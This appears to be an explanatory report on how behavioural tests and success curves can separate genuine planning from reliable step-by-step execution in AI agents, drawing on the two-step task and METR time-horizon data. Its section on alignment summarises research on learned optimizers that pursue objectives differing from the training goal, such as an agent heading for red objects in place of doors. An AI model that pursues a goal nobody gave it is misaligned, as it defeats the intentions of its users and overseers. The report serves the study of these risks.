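# Behavioral tests for telling internal planning from reliable stepwise execution in AI agents

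## How does planning differ from carrying out steps reliably?

An AI agent is a system that works toward a goal in several steps and sees results between them. Most current agents are large language models connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The tasks they can finish have quickly grown longer, and some software tasks would take a skilled person days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the gains are getting harder to measure. Agents may have become better at planning, which means working out future steps before acting, or they may just make fewer mistakes at each step. Behavioral tests try to distinguish these explanations by observing what an agent does, without examining the model's internals.

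Suppose an AI agent has to move a shop's customer database from an old server to a new one while the shop's website keeps taking orders. The job takes perhaps two hundred commands. The agent has to read the old table layouts, take a backup, create new tables, copy several million rows, compare the copies, point the website at the new server and shut the old one down. Copying takes six hours. Orders that arrive during that time go into parts of the old database that have already been copied, so the new database will lack them unless the agent turns on a change log before copying begins.

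Suppose two agents are each migrating a database, and both turn on the change log as their ninth command. The planning agent chooses this command by working backward from the switchover. The old and new databases must match at that point, and they won't if orders come in during the copy, so the agent needs something to record those orders from now on. The stepwise agent chooses the same command because it has just taken a backup, and in the migrations in its training data, a change log tended to come after a backup and before a copy. It keeps choosing the next sensible command in this way and almost never makes a mistake. Both agents end up issuing the same two hundred commands in the same order, so no one can tell from the record of actions which agent produced it.

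Real agents come close to this, at least in their scores. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that write a full plan and revise it only when necessary with agents that plan one step, look at the result and plan again. On question-answering tasks with well-defined tools, the agents that planned one step at a time were not consistently more accurate, and the agents that wrote a full plan used substantially less text. The authors think step-by-step planning may still be preferable where the environment is uncertain. The comparison varied only how much planning the designers asked for, so it doesn't show what the models computed before each action.

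### The terms

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) write it as π(a | h), the probability of each action a given the history of observations h. Every agent has a policy, whether or not it plans, because the term covers any process that turns observations into an action.

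Lookahead means working out what would follow an action before taking it. Planning depth is how many steps ahead a predicted outcome still changes the present choice. If the switchover is command 180, the planning agent's depth at command nine is at least 171 commands, or about four stages of the job, and it isn't obvious which unit is right. Depth is easier to measure in chess, where moves are a natural unit. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that one chess network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that this varies a lot with the position.

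A cached value is a stored estimate, learned in training, of how well an action turns out in the long run. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, it estimates the expected sum of all later rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. Here γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make distant rewards count for less.

Cached values can be very good. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through sequences of moves, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in many positions. They then trained a neural network to predict these roughly 15 billion estimates. Their program plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It runs no explicit search, yet it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

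Choosing one step at a time need not be short-sighted. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models a stepwise agent as one that always takes the action with the highest score û(s, a) in the current state s, and proves that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly over two or more steps. But the proof does not assume that the score reflects long-run results. If the score equalled the best achievable long-run return after each action, always taking the highest-scoring action would be the best possible policy. How well a stepwise agent does therefore depends on what its training built into the score.

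The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The measure comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve:

p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the agent's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half.

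The horizon measures how demanding a task is, not how many hours the agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the evaluation group METR keeps its current estimates, adds that a task must be a coherent whole. A thousand one-hour math problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks. Counting an agent's steps would be a poor substitute because repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. That paper calls a task long-horizon when the outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies or recovering from problems over many interactions. A stepwise agent that rereads its own notes could probably do all of that, so calling a task "long-horizon" does not imply that the agent looks ahead.

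### The two hypotheses

Under internal planning, the agent's present choice depends on a computation about later states or actions. This means that if the result of that computation changed while everything the agent had seen stayed the same, the action would change too. For example, if the planning agent had predicted that the databases would match anyway, it would have skipped the change log.

In stepwise execution, the agent's choice of action does not depend on its predictions about later steps. It chooses based on the present situation and what it learned in training, including cached values. An agent that predicts the trouble at the switchover is still executing stepwise at that moment if the prediction has no effect on what it does next.

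Researchers define planning slightly differently. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require that an agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when acting. This report uses a slightly looser definition, which also counts an agent that settles on one later action and works toward it without comparing alternatives. This is closer to the definition used by Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. In their standard example, a rhyming couplet, a model plans a line if it represents the rhyme word before writing the line, and if suppressing that representation changes the words leading up to the rhyme as well as removing the rhyme. If the model settles on a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, they call it improvisation.

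Neither hypothesis implies that an agent will succeed or fail. An agent that plans can predict wrongly, or it can plan perfectly and mistype a command. If one command in a hundred goes wrong and no error can be repaired, even a flawless plan of two hundred commands succeeds only about 13% of the time. Planning and reliability can therefore both improve, and the dispute is about how much of the improvement in performance each explains.

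Real agents can also mix the two. An agent might work out the order of the migration's stages in advance and then type each command from habit. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, switched between planning and improvisation on similar programming tasks, and even from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. It is therefore better to ask which choices an agent plans for, and how deeply, than whether it plans at all.

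According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, whether a system commits to a full plan or replans at every step varies with how uncertain its environment is, not with how sophisticated its model is. An agent that shows no long plan in a chaotic environment may therefore still be able to form one in a predictable environment.

### Where planning can happen

Planning can take place during training, in the network's activations while the agent acts, or in the written reasoning trace.

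A system can work through consequences at length during training and keep only the results. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) distinguishes decision-time planning, which uses a learned model of the world at the moment of choice, from background planning, which uses it beforehand to improve the policy. Wang and colleagues similarly describe reinforcement learning on language models as offline planning that ends up in the model's parameters.

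That work is finished before the agent encounters the shop's database, so it does not count as internal planning here. The question is whether the agent does new work on the later stages of its current task, and an agent that runs on stored results does not. One could still call the earlier work planning done in advance, which is roughly the sense of "amortized" in the title of the chess paper.

Activations are the numbers a network computes between reading its input and producing its output. Lookahead in activations counts as planning, even though it leaves no text behind. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports signs of it in Leela, a chess network. This complicates the cached-values explanation. Ruoss and colleagues added no explicit search to their player, but its network could still look ahead internally when it rates a move.

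The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while thinking, before it acts or answers. Planning in the trace is "internal" in the sense that the agent makes the plan itself instead of receiving it from someone else. It counts as planning if the agent's action depends on it, which may often not be the case. For example, an agent that writes a sound migration plan and then ignores it has not planned in this sense. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls the mismatch between plan and action the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap" and asks whether agents that commit to a way of planning fall back to reacting one step at a time.

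The definitions above describe planning by its mechanism, but it can also be defined by behavior. Guez and colleagues deliberately took the behavioral approach, looking for an agent that copes with new situations, learns from little data and does better with extra time to think. Their agent had no built-in model of the world, but it showed all of these traits in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. They also asked how to classify a network trained to copy a planning process almost perfectly. Such a network plans by the behavioral definition, but whether it plans by the mechanistic one depends on whether it learned the process or only the answers.

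An agent can also have the machinery for planning without showing it in its behavior. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network whose learned priors override its lookahead when it chooses a move. Since planning is defined here by its mechanism, an agent's behavior can only be strong or weak evidence for it.

### Why the difference matters for alignment

Much of the interest goes back to a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good network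 weights. The worry is that training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that differs from the one used in training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training performance would be the same either way. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may navigate capably to a red object instead of a door.

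They also give a reason to expect search to appear. Say that training has a total effort P to spend, and that the system will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the amount of search the trained system does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the training effort it takes to produce a system that can search that much. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

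When an agent must handle N situations, the effort put into ready-made habits is divided among all of them, while search at the moment of acting goes entirely to the situation at hand. As N grows, search comes to contribute more than habits do. This is a toy model, and a penalty on running time pushes the other way, favoring habits worked out in advance. Still, an agent that has to work on anybody's software seems to face a very large N, which would favor search.

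If agents finish longer tasks only because they make fewer mistakes, that alone is not evidence of internal search. Evidence of internal planning would be more relevant to the worry about dangerous optimizers, because an agent that can work out how to reach a distant result might do the same for a goal that nobody gave it. But it would fall well short of showing that the agent is a dangerous optimizer, since planning as defined here doesn't require the agent to represent an objective internally, and most planning presumably serves the user's task. A stepwise agent can also do harm if it has learned to respond to the wrong cue.

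The theory is also unsettled. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent unsafe goal.

### Rival readings of the recent gains

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues that small gains in single-step accuracy compound into large gains in the length of task a model can complete, and that models fail at longer versions of simple tasks because they make mistakes in execution.

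Agents may get further because they notice errors and try something else. Kwa and colleagues credit this, along with greater reliability, better logical reasoning and better tool use.

Training may have given the agent better habits by storing the results of more planning in its weights, so the next sensible step is more often the right one in the long run.

Models now reason at length in writing before acting. They may work out later steps in some of that text, and this may change what the agent does.

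Networks may have learned silent lookahead, which means computing future steps in their activations. However, *Internalizing the Future* (2026) calls the prevailing approach to long tasks "fundamentally reactive" and proposes training this kind of foresight into the policy.

Kwa and colleagues also sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4 and only 2 of 32 by the later model o1, while poor planning or tool choice accounted for 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's. The drop in repeated actions may reflect better recovery from errors, but these counts don't show whether o1 planned any better than GPT-4, because o1's failures came from harder tasks and the second category combines planning with tool choice.

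## Can behavior alone show that an agent plans?

In principle it can't. For any record of what an agent did, someone could write a list of situations and actions that reproduces the record with no lookahead at all. A stronger version of this argument covers everything the agent would ever do, and it relies on cached values. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from then on. Leaving out any discount for distant rewards,

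Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to the next situation s′, R is the reward received on the way, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The sum runs over all possible next situations. The best policy is then simply

π*(s) = argmax Q*(s, a)

which means taking the action with the highest value.

A planning agent can work out these values at the moment of choice, by following the first equation forward through its model of the world. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, contrast this with Q-learning, a method that adjusts a stored value after each action:

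Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and α sets how far one experience moves the stored value. With enough experience, the stored values approach the true long-run values, but the agent never learns where its actions lead. For example, it learns that turning left at a certain crossing is good without learning which street is on the left.

Once the stored values are exact, both agents choose the same action in every situation, including any a tester might invent, except when actions are tied for best. In the database migration, a stepwise agent with exact values would turn on the change log whenever orders could arrive during the copy and leave it off otherwise.

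### What exact values would cost

The argument holds only if the values are exact in every situation, and for most tasks no agent could store that many values. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025), people played four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. Even this small game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. At one byte each, their values would fill 12,000 terabytes, while a language model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes. Software jobs presumably have many more possible situations than this game.

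A network can compress its values instead of storing them in a table, and so rate positions it has never seen, as the chess player built by Ruoss and colleagues does. But compression only works if new situations resemble old ones in the ways that affect their value. When they look similar but differ in those ways, a cached value will tend to be wrong, while an agent that works out the consequences may still judge the situation correctly. Working out consequences can also take less experience. Guez and colleagues note that an agent can often learn the rules of chess more efficiently than the value of every position.

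The argument still holds, but the reply makes it much less useful to a skeptic. An agent with enough stored experience could produce any behavior without planning, but we can ask how much experience a particular agent would need and whether it could plausibly have had it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned a related idea into a theorem. Take an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as n subgoals in order. Suppose its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Its choices alone are then enough to recover the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

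√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and see which one it chooses. Its choice is evidence of which way is more likely to work. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.68 for an agent that can handle two subgoals, which is too large to be useful, but only about 0.10 for one that can handle fifty. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover anything about these probabilities from agents that are optimal only at goals they can reach with their next action.

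This result concerns what an agent has learned, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its world, which an agent working on a server does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds that are partly hidden. But if every state looks the same to an agent, its choices can't reveal how the states are connected.

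### The two-step task

Psychologists have spent years studying a small version of this problem in people. Their best-known tool is the two-step task. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave the task to 17 people for 201 trials each.

On each trial, a person first picks option A or option B. Option A leads to a green screen 70% of the time (a common transition) and to a yellow screen 30% of the time (a rare one). Option B reverses these probabilities. Each screen then offers two more options, each with a payout probability that drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

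The revealing trials are those where a rare transition ends in a reward. Suppose that every option starts with an estimated value of 0.50, and that each result moves an estimate halfway toward 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. Someone picks A, lands on the yellow screen against the odds, picks an option there and wins. A simple learner of cached values raises the value of A to 0.75 and picks A again. A planner raises the value of the winning option on the yellow screen to 0.75, and then works out what each first choice is worth:

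A: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner therefore switches to B, even though it was A that had just led to a win. Choices are noisy in practice, so the full pattern is one of tendencies:

| Last trial | Learner of cached values | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats first choice | Repeats first choice |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
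| Rare transition, reward | Repeats first choice | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats first choice |

People used both planned and cached values. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues also fitted a model that blends the two, and it explained the choices better than either kind of value alone. The median person gave 39% of the weight to planned values and 61% to cached ones.

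### Agents that look like planners

An agent that doesn't plan can produce the pattern in the table more easily than it seems. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several kinds of agent on the original task and on a simplified version. In the simplified version, common transitions happen 80% of the time and there is no second choice. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

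Here even the simple learner of cached values showed the planner's pattern, although it is built to ignore transitions. The learner is more likely to pick the better option when its two stored values are far apart, and picking the better option makes rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones more likely. Trials of these two kinds therefore tend to begin with a strong preference, which often lasts into the next trial and looks like a reaction to the transition. The false signal disappeared when Akam and colleagues added a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

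They also built two agents that still look like planners after this correction. One, the "reward-as-cue" agent, bases its next choice on the last result. It learns to pick A after a reward on the green screen and B after a reward on the yellow one, and to do the opposite when there was no reward. This is a habit made of four fixed rules, but the agent switches after a rewarded rare transition, as a planner would. Checking earlier trials reveals the difference, because only the last trial affects this agent's choice, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier trials, with less weight on older ones.

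The "latent-state" agent is harder to detect. It keeps a running estimate of which screen currently gives more reward and has a habitual choice for each case. It never predicts where a choice will lead. Yet it produced much the same pattern as the planner, even when many past trials were considered, and it earned about as much reward in the simplified task.

Akam and colleagues could still separate the planner from the latent-state agent by model comparison, which fits each candidate strategy to the choices and checks which one makes them most probable. For each agent, the model of its actual strategy fit best. But this took 10 simulated sessions of 10,000 trials per agent, and the differences were small, particularly in the original task. Real experiments have far fewer trials, and real subjects may mix strategies and are unlikely to follow any of the fitted models exactly. An AI agent can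 complete 100,000 trials, which solves the shortage of data but not the other two problems.

Most people in these studies probably weren't using such shortcuts. Akam and colleagues point out that people usually do only about 200 trials and know the rules beforehand, while the shortcuts probably take long practice to learn. This argument is weaker for language models, because their training may amount to a great deal of practice.

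### When planning earns nothing

Another weakness of the original task is that planning hardly helps. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the simple learner of cached values won on 55.8%. Choosing at random throughout wins 50%.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found no benefit from planning across a wide range of learning speeds and degrees of randomness. They traced this to five features of the task. The chances of reward are too similar, and they change slowly enough for cached values to track them. Rare transitions often send a planner to the wrong screen. Each screen has two options, so both screens usually offer a decent one and the first choice matters less. A single win or loss is weak evidence of how good an option is. Fixing any one of these features made little difference, but fixing all five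 made the link between planning and reward about 230 times stronger.

The redesigned task has two starting screens, each with its own pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Each planet gives between −4 and 5 points, and the number drifts over time. If an agent that plans finds that the red planet is giving many points, it can use this from either starting screen, whereas an agent that relies on cached values has to learn it separately for each pair of ships.

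Kool and colleagues gave one group of people the original task and another group the new one. The correlation between planning and earnings was 0.10 in the original task, which could easily be chance, and 0.55 in the new one. People also planned more in the new task, where the median weight on planned values was 0.48, compared with 0.27 in the original. The greater reward for planning may not be the reason, since the new task also had predictable transitions and the possibility of losing points, and either might encourage planning.

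An agent's total reward on the original task therefore doesn't show whether it plans, and an agent that shows no sign of planning there might still plan when it has a reason to. Holton and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They found little planning on the two-step task in either patients or healthy people. In four-in-a-row, a fitted model of search showed that the patients looked fewer moves ahead than the comparison groups. The richer task was evidently the better test, but the fitted model assumes that players search, so it would presumably assign some planning depth even to a player who didn't.

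### Planning that looks like habit

Planning can also be mistaken for habit. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, considered a person who plans over whole sequences, such as "left, then right", and carries out the chosen sequence while ignoring the screen in between. A reward raises the value of the whole sequence, whichever screen appeared in the middle, so the person tends to press "left" again after a rewarded rare transition. Researchers would normally take this for habit. In simulations, an agent that chose between single actions and sequences in this way, with no separate system of cached values, reproduced the mixture of planning-like and habit-like choices seen in people.

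Dezfouli and Balleine tested this by looking at second choices on trials where the second screen differed from the previous trial's. After a win, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even though the options were different. They would do this if they were carrying out the two choices as a single sequence, but not if they had a separate habit for each screen.

Morris and Cushman later showed that planning over sequences resembles habit only if people represent the task as ending in either "reward" or "no reward", regardless of the path taken. They instead gave each path its own payoff, which drifted between −5 and 5 points. A simulated planner over sequences no longer looked habitual, but the 96 people they analyzed still did. The same people also showed the signs of running sequences, so people apparently use both habits and sequences.

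AI agents do something similar when they write a twenty-line script and run it in one go. Such an agent won't react if something unexpected happens at line seven, but that doesn't show it can't plan, because it could have planned the steps while writing the script.

### Rules for testing AI agents

A test of planning should use situations that the agent hasn't met in training, and a new cover story isn't enough to make a situation new. Centaur is a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions, including choices in the two-step task. It could still predict people's choices when magic carpets replaced the spaceships in that task, but the underlying structure was the same. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave five other language models information about the task but no special training, and these models matched human choices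 about as well as Centaur did. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to estimate the models' probabilities by sampling answers repeatedly, but it supports their broader point that very different internal processes can produce the same choices.

A better test changes the task's structure so that the shortcuts fail. Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing which first choice leads to which screen. The location of the last reward then no longer indicates what to choose, while a planner only has to update its model of the transitions. A latent-state agent could in theory still succeed, but it would need to track combinations of where rewards occurred and which choices led there. Revaluation tests, which change a goal or a route after learning, use a similar idea.

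The task must also reward planning more than the best available shortcut, and designers can check this before they test any agent. In the simplified task of Akam and colleagues, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the simple learner of cached values on 59.4%, but the best shortcut, the latent-state agent, did about as well as the planner.

This is one reason to simulate the rival strategies first. Another is to check that the analysis works, since researchers know exactly how their simulated agents choose. Kool and colleagues simulated 200 agents with known weights on planning, then estimated those weights from the agents' choices alone. The correlation between true and estimated weights was 0.68. That is good enough to compare large groups of people, but rather imprecise for judging one AI agent, which would need more trials. The simulated rivals should also include an agent that plans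 over whole sequences, or the test may classify good planners as acting from habit.

Finally, testers should compare fitted models instead of relying on a single score. In the redesigned task of Kool and colleagues, a pure learner of cached values and an agent that also plans repeat their choices in much the same way from one trial to the next. Only models that take the whole history into account can distinguish them. Even then, the chosen model fits best only among the models compared. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, reanalyzed four sets of human data with a model in which people choose partly to learn how rewarding an option is. It described two of the datasets better than the usual model, which combines planned and cached values, and the other two about equally well.

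There will always be some strategy that nobody thought to include. Akam and colleagues suggest using brain recordings when behavior can't settle the question. AI researchers can test for planning even more directly by altering a network's internal plans and seeing whether its actions change, as Bush and colleagues did.

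## What does the shape of a success curve reveal?

A success curve plots how often an agent succeeds against the length of the task. Its shape looks like promising evidence, because the simplest version of stepwise execution predicts one particular curve. Suppose that a task takes n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p however the others went, and that any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of success is then

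S(n) = pⁿ

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Here it is 1 − p at every step. A constant hazard gives the agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom: its chance of success halves whenever the task grows by

ln 0.5 / ln p

steps. With p = 0.99 the half-life is about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 it is about 693. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore do tasks about ten times as long, without looking ahead at all.

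Repairing mistakes has the same effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats pⁿ as only a baseline, and describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error or beyond rescue. In that model, survival over a long task depends mainly on how readily the agent detects and repairs its errors. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and immediately repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand is fatal, and the half-life is again 693 steps. So the curve doesn't even show whether a stepwise agent makes few mistakes or fixes most of them.

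### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to the agents that METR had tested. Instead of counting steps, he assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need to do the task. Dividing up a task then doesn't change the chance of completing it, so one hour-long task is as risky as six ten-minute tasks in a row. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

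The model also predicts that the longest task an agent can do 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of its 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise. His exponential curves fit the data roughly as well as METR's logistic ones and needed one parameter instead of two, but he compared them by eye, without a formal test. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

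The constant-hazard model fit human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 0.4% on twelve-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that is the value for six hours.) Their actual rate on twelve-hour tasks was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve may combine people of different ability.

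### Hazard rates that fall

To let the hazard change with length, one can use the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, λ stretches or compresses the curve, and k sets its shape. The hazard at t is (k/λ)(t/λ)ᵏ⁻¹. As t grows, the hazard stays constant if k = 1, falls if k < 1, and rises if k > 1. With k = 0.6, for example, each doubling of t lowers the hazard by about 24%.

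In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found that k was below 1 for every model. For humans it was lower still, at about 0.37. Hamilton's results led Ord to give up the constant hazard, and in February he concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's hazard falls as a task proceeds. The table shows what these values of k would mean for three performers who all have a 50% time horizon of one hour.

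| Shape | 1-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 99% | 50% | 0.4% |
| k = 0.6 | 94% | 50% | 9% |
| k = 0.37 (humans) | 86% | 50% | 22% |

A low k isn't better or worse overall. It means more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones.

Ord describes the models' k values as clustered around 0.6, while Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9. The difference matters because at k = 0.9, doubling the length lowers the hazard by only about 7%, which is close to Ord's original model.

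According to Ord, newer models improved through λ, while k hardly changed. A larger λ lowers the hazard by the same proportion at every length, which is consistent with newer agents just making fewer mistakes everywhere, but also with planning. In the formula, t appears only as t/λ, so doubling λ means that an agent now does two-hour tasks as well as it used to do one-hour tasks. An agent that learned to avoid dead ends by planning, and so finished every task in half as many steps, would improve in exactly this way. Planning would change k only if it helped more at some lengths than at others, and the definition of planning doesn't imply that it must.

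### How firm are the curves?

The data barely constrain the shape of the success curve. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but that the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is one twentieth as long under the Weibull. The data include too few short tasks, and too few failures on them, to show which estimate is right.

In March 2026, METR refitted its own data with about a dozen curves. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top-performing model at the time, the reasonable curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. METR also changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Failures on trivial tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, and a shallower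 curve drops below 50% at a longer task length.

METR then checked how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best, while the Weibull and most of the other logistic curves did about equally well. Giving each model its own slope made the predictions worse. If the slopes of individual models are mostly noise, the steepness of an agent's curve is unlikely to show whether it plans. The longest tasks don't help much either, because METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

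### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Even a precisely measured curve could show a hazard that falls because of the mix of tasks rather than anything about the agent. For example, half the tasks of every length might be easy, with a 0.9 chance that the agent gets through each hour, and half might be hard, with a 0.3 chance.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent survival in the latest hour |
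|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 hours | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 3 hours | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

Each number in the last column is the overall success rate divided by the rate for tasks one hour shorter. This ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.84 even though the agent's hazard on any given task never changes. It rises because hard tasks contribute almost no successes as tasks get longer, and by three hours about 96% of the successes come from easy tasks. The overall curve can therefore make an agent look as if it gets steadier as it works when it doesn't.

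Ord warned about this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper. METR's curves are susceptible to it because METR compares different tasks of different lengths and never gives an agent the same task at two lengths. METR also scores each run as a pass or a fail, without using information about when the run went wrong.

Zhao proved that whenever the slope β of METR's logistic curve is 1 or less (using natural logarithms), some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. Zhao also considered tasks that differ in difficulty but share a Weibull shape w. For these tasks, a Weibull fit to the whole suite with k = 0.6 shows only that w is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks that all had constant hazards, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the value that convinced Ord.

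This suggests why k hardly changed between models. It may largely measure how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and METR gave the models much the same tasks.

Tasks of equal length seem to differ greatly in difficulty. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of typical difficulty 80% of the time if they were about 21 minutes long. For tasks picked at random, the length was only 0.8 minutes, because hard tasks lower the average success rate. The size of this gap is disputed. A statistician who works with METR replied to Moss that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the human times as differences in difficulty, since many of those times are estimates rather than measurements. Such errors also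 flatten the success curve, so they can look like a falling hazard too.

The time humans take on a task may be an uneven scale for measuring its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A bend in a success curve may reflect this unevenness rather than a change in how the agent works.

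### Running the same task again

METR usually runs each agent several times on each task, and these repeated runs contain information that the curve lacks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on a task's length and on independent chance in each run, the agent would always succeed or always fail in about 60% of these sets of runs. The actual figure was 83%. An agent that succeeds half the time on hour-long tasks apparently tends to complete some of them every time and others never.

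That counts against the simplest account of stepwise execution, in which all tasks of the same length are equally likely to fail and failures come from random slips, but not against stepwise execution in general. A stepwise agent that had never learned to turn on a change log would spoil the database migration every time, and so would a planning agent that always mispredicted what happens to new orders during the copy.

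Zhao used the same agreement between runs to estimate w. In the example above, the chance that an agent succeeds twice on a one-hour task is (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.45, which is also its chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task. This match holds for any mixture of constant hazards. More generally, succeeding twice on a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once on a task of length

2^(1/w) · t

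If the hazard rises within tasks, 1/w is below 1 and the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

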